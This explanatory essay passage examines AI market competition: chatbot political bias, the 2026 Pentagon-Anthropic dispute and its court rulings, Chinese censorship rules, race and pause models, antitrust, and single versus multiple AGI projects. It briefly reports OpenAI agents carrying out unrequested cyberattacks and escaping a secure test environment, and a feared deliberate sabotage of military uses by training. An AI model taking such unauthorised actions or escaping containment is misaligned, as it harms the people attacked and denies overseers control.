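*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions if they saw it as politically biased. This distrust protects people from a captured assistant, but it also makes them less likely to accept an honest correction. With several assistants, people might accept the correction from one they trust.

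### Separate facts for each party

Rival assistants could give each party its own version of the facts, as partisan television channels can. On climate change this has only partly happened, since four of the six models in Timoneda's audit gave sceptics and believers almost the same answers. Grok gave sceptics a noticeably different answer. The Times test also found that Grok, which had previously declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, now blamed the left.

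A single assistant can divide people almost as much as two can. When GPT took a position on abortion, its average position differed by up to 3.6 points between kinds of user. If liberals used GPT and strong conservatives used Grok, the gap could reach 8.3 points. With DeepSeek alone, the gap was as large as 8.1 points. ChatGPT can also adapt to politics it infers from a user's saved instructions and earlier conversations, according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025).

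Competition could make this worse. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Timoneda notes that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A company that fears losing customers has a further reason to tell them what they want to hear, while a dominant one risks less by disagreeing. However, when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, Republicans became slightly more interested in using them. A company might therefore gain customers by making its assistant more even-handed.

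## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every US government agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Within hours its rival OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. A federal judge in California later ruled the ban illegal, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems.

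The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not leave it without AI. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have had a far greater effect, but the government would also have had a stronger case for taking control of the company.

### The terms Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these limits for two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and gave xAI a similar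 contract.

That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so every supplier would face the same demand.

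Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It objected to surveillance because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible. "Lawful uses" might therefore include things they never considered. For example, suppose an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been. Its staff could never study the movements of millions of people, but a model could list everyone who regularly attends a certain mosque or union meeting.

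The Pentagon says it wants neither of the uses Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. In public, at least, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about the uses themselves.

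Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. An Anthropic executive testified that the company had offered a clause disclaiming any right to veto lawful operational decisions, as *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* reports. But Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, testified that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Both accounts could be true, since the clause covered operations in general and the calls would have concerned only prohibited uses.

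On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

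Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump announced the government-wide ban, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The court rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

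| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Suspended the ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled the ban and the first designation illegal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

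The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is nothing like sabotage. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority in Washington held that this law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

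The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She based this partly on Michael's memo justifying the designation, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, regardless of the company's opinions on AI safety.

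Lin's explanation fits the broader measures better. The ban covered agencies with no military role, and the government admitted that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But the Pentagon could have had a sound reason to stop buying Claude even if it had none for the broader measures.

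As a result, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against all other business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Neither result is final. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit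 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The government's case

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

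The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Once the military has installed Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government's remaining concern was that the military would want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic decides how to train them. A company that objected to some military uses could train a model to do them badly or to refuse. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument, writing that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

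There is some truth to this, because an owner can shape a model in many ways, as happened with Grok in 2025. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Lin found no evidence that these tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the Washington judges suggested that unpredictable technology, combined with distrust of the company selling it, could be reason enough to see a risk. OpenAI's models are equally unpredictable, so only the distrust set Anthropic apart.

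A simpler argument for the government, which does not depend on sabotage, is that military planners need to know in advance what their tools will do, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude.

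### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. The government's power over the company came mainly from its influence on other customers.

More than a hundred of those customers quickly contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Hegseth's order to contractors could have done far more damage. Read literally, it would have covered Google, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies Gemini to the Pentagon.

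Refusing also brought in new customers. The D.C. Circuit (2026) noted in its April order that Amodei had told staff the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. It also quoted a trade publication's suggestion that the $200 million might be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. The court took this as one reason to doubt how much harm the company was suffering.

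Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A dominant AI company would have even more, so this protection depends more on the number of buyers than on the number of sellers. The March injunction suspended the harshest measures after less than a month, so it is impossible to say how well Anthropic would have done without the courts.

The public learned about the terms because the two sides argued in the press and in court. Lin's ruling describes private emails and a closed meeting with Hegseth, and the government publicly filed its entire record of the decision. This disclosure did not require rival companies, although some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, helped by filing a brief in support of Anthropic. The public would have learned much less from a supplier that quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

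### How quickly the Pentagon could replace Claude

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor. Google and xAI were also supplying models for GenAI.mil.

Removing Claude took much longer than signing a new contract. In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove it, but did not report until the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. By then it had also removed them from Maven Smart System, a military data system made by Palantir. The switch took about seven months from the ban, even though several alternatives were on the market. Military users had built Claude into other software, which creates the switching costs that Marciniak describes for businesses.

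The alternatives may also have been worse than Anthropic's models. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. White House officials were also discussing with Amodei how the government could use it. A company with a clearly better model keeps some bargaining power until its rivals catch up.

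The ban may also have influenced companies outside the dispute. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. As with Peru's television owners in the 1990s, a government can use one threat to influence many companies with little extra effort.

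### If the Pentagon had had only one supplier

If Anthropic had been the only supplier, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that other companies were waiting. Anthropic's refusal would have left the Pentagon to accept the two limits, use weaker AI or force the company to cooperate. Opponents of mass surveillance might welcome that leverage, but it would also let the owner of the only good model refuse to help defend an ally, or demand lower taxes in return for an update. Voters could not directly remove that owner.

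If Anthropic had been the only supplier, banning it would mostly have hurt the military, so the threat to use the Defense Production Act would have been more believable. Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. With only one supplier, there would have been no contradiction because the company really would have been essential, and officials could have said so in court.

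Judges might also have been more sympathetic to the government if there had been only one supplier. In April the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. The court would probably have been at least as reluctant to let the only supplier withdraw. However, compelling a company to work raises different legal questions from excluding one, so the April order is only a rough guide.

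Forcing Anthropic to comply would have worked better at first than later. The two limits were only written terms, so the military could have ignored them while using the version of Claude it already had. A new version would have required the company's engineers, who could have quit, worked slowly or disagreed about what the model should refuse. A government in that position would have good reason to put its own people in charge of training, and some proposals for building advanced AI would bring government and developer together from the start.

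A government takeover would also affect the system's other users. If one company supplied both the military and the public, officials who took control of it to get a surveillance tool would also control the assistant that citizens use to read about surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon could get military AI from OpenAI without taking control of Claude, and the public could keep using Claude as before.

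Having several suppliers therefore made a takeover less necessary, but it did little to limit surveillance. A supplier's contract binds the Pentagon only while it uses that supplier's model. A law against using AI to track Americans in bulk would apply to any model, though someone would still have to detect violations.

### Using contracts to influence what AI says

The US government can also use its purchases to influence AI systems' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology to avoid. The order covers only models the government buys, so companies can still sell other versions to the public.

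An AI company can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. This can prevent conflicts between the needs of officials and those of the public. For example, in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. But separate versions cost money to build and test, and a company may find it cheaper to change its main model for everyone. A rule about government purchases would then also change the answers schoolchildren get.

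A government can reasonably ask for neutrality, and some people want it from their own chatbots. The danger is that the government, as the customer, decides what counts as neutral. A later administration could keep the same contract terms and apply them to a different list of ideas. Competition gives some protection because a company can give up government sales and keep its other customers. But after February 2026, any company considering this would have to consider that it might lose more than the contract.

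The "any lawful use" clause shows how one large buyer can make competing suppliers more alike. If every AI company that wants military work accepts the clause, the Pentagon can choose among several models, but none of them comes with limits beyond those set by law. The clause applies only to the Pentagon's use, so companies can still set different rules for other customers.

### China's rules for every competitor

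The Chinese government can limit what chatbots say to the public without negotiating with each AI company. Since August 2023, national rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited content that undermines state power or national unity. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and many others compete under these rules. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

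A Chinese user who suspects that one chatbot is withholding an answer can try another, but the second company has to follow the same rules. The government also doesn't have to pay companies to stay silent, as Montesinos did in Peru, because a company that publishes a forbidden answer can lose its right to operate instead of gaining customers. Another competitor would make Chinese chatbots cheaper or better at writing code, but not more open about 1989.

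Despite the rules, Chinese models can still give different answers to different users on some subjects. In Timoneda's audit, DeepSeek's average position on abortion varied more with the user's politics than any other model's did. American abortion law is not a sensitive subject for the Chinese government. A test of general political questions could miss the few subjects on which a model's government insists on particular answers, and so make the model look freer than it is.

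Open-weight models let people outside China avoid its censorship rules. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. But a company offering this version to the public in China would be under the same rules as DeepSeek, so people there, who most need its answers, would have the most trouble getting them.

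An American president has no comparable power over what all chatbots say, partly because the First Amendment limits laws about speech. Contracts and threats of exclusion are weaker tools, and a company can challenge them in court, as Anthropic did. These tools can still change what chatbot companies offer if enough companies decide that fighting isn't worth it.

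## Rival AI companies and the attempts to slow down in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next AI model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days.

If one company slows down while its rivals continue, the public gains little time, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. A sole developer could stop without anyone's agreement, but no competitor would push it to be careful.

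### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

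The danger depends on what the teams know about one another and on three numbers:

- n is the number of teams.
- µ is the importance of skill. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning.
- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, they all settle on the same level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

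s = µ / (e × n)

Suppose µ is 2 and e is 1. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about half a point. Its AI also becomes one point more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway. With two teams, that happens half the time, so the loss is also half a point and the team gains nothing overall. With five teams, it happens only a fifth of the time, so the loss is 0.2 points and the team benefits from cutting safety. The teams keep cutting until their safety is 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster. They stop there because winning is now worth so much less that the gain from a further cut has also fallen to 0.2 points (0.5 × 0.4).

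The race leaves all five teams worse off. If they had all stayed fully safe, each would have had a 20% chance of building an AI that works, but after the race each has only an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4). Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 would reduce the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one way of lowering enmity, a promise by AI companies to share any enormous profits.

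The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 21.9% |

Teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows everyone's skill, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the most risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

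AI companies probably most resemble the last column, since leaderboards and frequent releases show roughly who is ahead. The percentages are only illustrations, though, because nobody knows µ or e for the AI industry. The model also assumes that a team can remove all risk by going slowly enough.

The model also has only one race, so no team can respond to what another does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance. The firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. If the risk of disaster is high enough, neither races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

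### From private pledges to a White House accord

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By June it was saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision among its reasons.

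In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

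OpenAI head Sam Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had opposed slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race.

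On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Two days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

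On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

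In early December Reuters reported the first deadlines. The six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors could find out whether a company keeps its safety promises, but hiring them doesn't require any company to slow down.

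### What six weeks achieved

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He said no incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

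The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay in starting pretraining. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research, so it could keep improving its methods while it waited.

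Lifland's group expected more from another of Amodei's promises. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable AI. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay it by about two months.

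Even the longer wait would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model of AI progress to estimate the effect on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is nearly as good. These forecasts all depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They also estimate only the time gained, and Anthropic's delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the model harder to steal or better behaved.

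Rivals further limit the benefit of a pause. Suppose one company would reach a dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest competitor on 15 June. If the first company stops everything for six weeks, the capability still arrives on 15 June, so the public gains two weeks. The gain can't exceed the leader's lead over the next company, and a delay by a company that is behind gains nothing. More competitors will usually mean a shorter lead. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

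### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

American law treats a company's own decision to wait differently from an agreement with its competitors to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. If two AI companies each plan to release a model in March and agree to wait until June, customers get both models three months late. A court could treat this as a limit on output, like an agreement between two steelmakers to close their furnaces.

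Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety standards. Felstead explains that an effective pause would need firm commitments, ways of checking compliance and penalties for cheating, but that these would also be good evidence of an illegal agreement. A looser version, in which each company decides for itself under public pressure, carries little legal risk, but nobody can rely on it.

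Arguing that the pause protects the public might not help. The Supreme Court once rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which said that competing on price would endanger public safety. The Court saw this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic about AI because a disaster could harm many people who never bought the product. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, so its lawyers might advise against taking the risk.

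Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products on behalf of other subscribers. They argued that the company leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself. They would still have to prove that the companies had made an agreement, and statements of support on social media may not be enough.

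Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one before starting work. Officials had given them some reason for caution. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted a strong American AI industry but not unlawful information-sharing and collaboration.

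The government could make agreements legally safer in several ways. According to ProMarket, companies can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration. The Mercatus Center reports that the department and the Federal Trade Commission have also asked for comments on new guidelines to replace the ones they withdrew. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required every developer to stop when its model passed a danger threshold, the companies would be obeying the law instead of conspiring.

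A good reason not to exempt AI companies from competition law altogether is that rivals meeting to discuss safety could agree to raise prices or to delay a harmless improvement that customers want. A company in the lead might also favor an agreement that stops others from catching up.

### Whether competition made companies safer

Competition can also reward safety if customers learn which companies are careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model in which the public may find out that a company has ignored safety and then refuse its products. Suppose two companies share a market in proportion to their speed, and ignoring safety makes a company twice as fast. If both are safe, each gets half the market. A company that ignores safety while its rival doesn't gets two-thirds, or nothing if the public finds out. With a 25% chance of exposure,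 its expected share is also half (0.75 × 2/3), so any higher chance makes safety the better choice.

Amodei calls this kind of competition a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterwards. This evidence is first-hand, but Amodei heads a company that benefits from the story, and he does not say how many practices rivals adopted.

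Rival companies took some steps in the same direction in 2026. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that month's accord recommended similar steps across the industry. But the White House arranged the accord, so competition was probably not the only reason for these steps. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though its competitors were still releasing models, which shows that competition doesn't always force a company to release a model. The reported reason was OpenAI's own tests, though it may also have feared losing customers if the model misbehaved.

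There is less evidence that rivals exposed failings the public would otherwise have missed. Amodei drew attention to the attacks by OpenAI's agents, but the independent evaluator METR had already published an investigation in August. He also acknowledged similar, less serious incidents at Anthropic. It is also unclear whether exposure harms a company much, since the Pentagon gave xAI a large contract in the same month that its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler.

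Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to race on both superintelligence and safety. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but that being ahead also speeds up the field. The events of 2026 fit both views, since companies accepted more testing and outside oversight but announced only short delays.

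### A developer without rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team without competitors would have no reason to cut safety, because the only drawback of safety is that a team may fall behind its rivals. A real company without competitors might still cut safety to earn money sooner or because it underestimated the danger. But it could stop for a year without being overtaken and without making an agreement that a court might find illegal. It would have to stop its research too, because delaying only pretraining, as Anthropic did, would gain little even without rivals.

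When several companies develop AI, the most careless or optimistic one can put everybody at risk by releasing a dangerous model it wrongly judges safe. With a sole developer, only one company could make that mistake. If several companies relied on the same faulty safety test, however, they would probably all make the same mistake, so having a sole developer would reduce the risk by less.

A sole developer would not face the pressure that Amodei describes. A researcher who disliked its safety practices could not join a more careful competitor, and customers could not switch to one. The public would also find it harder to judge whether an accident was the company's fault or a problem with the technology. After the attacks by OpenAI's agents, people could at least ask whether other companies' agents had done the same.

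With only one developer, pressure to slow down would have to come from the company's own staff, independent evaluators or the government. A government could stop a sole developer with a single order. According to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. But a government that wanted better weapons could just as easily press the company to go faster.

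Some proposals would merge the leading developers to make slowing down easier. Merging only American companies would still leave Chinese rivals, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so even a single American developer would probably need an international agreement.

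## Building advanced AI in one project or several

Merging the leading AI developers into one project would end the race between them, but it would also remove the outsiders best able to check the project's work. Researchers at Forethought judged in 2024 that a single Western project to build AGI would probably do more harm than good, though they were very unsure.

Most of the arguments concern AI that nobody has built yet, but there is some practical evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. About three weeks later, a British government institute found that a model OpenAI had already released was nearly as capable.

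### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. A dominant AI company is not a singleton if a government can shut it down.

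All singletons can solve global coordination problems. For example, a singleton could end an arms race by ordering both sides to stop and checking that they had. Bostrom also thinks a singleton could prevent one state or small group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources, if the singleton existed before anyone had such a lead.

The main danger is that the singleton is a bad one. When a single country ruins its economy, some of its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to neighbours that do better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to make these things possible, so "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom writes. A good singleton could reduce this danger by letting its regions try different policies, but surveillance and other technology might keep a bad one in power for ever. Bostrom thought it more likely than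 not that a singleton would eventually form.

One national AI project would not be a singleton at first, because other countries would still have their own AI and armies. It could become one if its AI got so far ahead that nobody could resist it.

### A single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

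Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also compete, and a government could slow several companies by regulating them without merging them. Competing companies have reasons that a single project would lack to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research.

The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and would be twelve months ahead if they pooled their chips. The longer lead would give them more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own companies, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. An American government that had justified its merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

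Security has a similar trade-off. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without its maker's permission. Fewer projects would give thieves fewer security systems to break into. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one project. With three projects whose risks are unrelated, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A single project's risk would be 10%, but it would also be a more tempting target. If foreign spies tried hard enough to raise its risk to 27%, it would be no safer than the three projects together. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which has more resources and a stronger motive.

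They oppose centralisation mainly because it would give one project so much power. No other Western company would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. With no competitors to keep up with, it would also have less reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world would have weaker tools. And it would probably become closer to the government, since a president has limited time for AI companies and could give all of it to one.

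Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" and list several ways they could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several projects well enough, or to regulate the race between them. China might be unable to speed up in response to a merger. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably care more about ending the race than about concentrated power.

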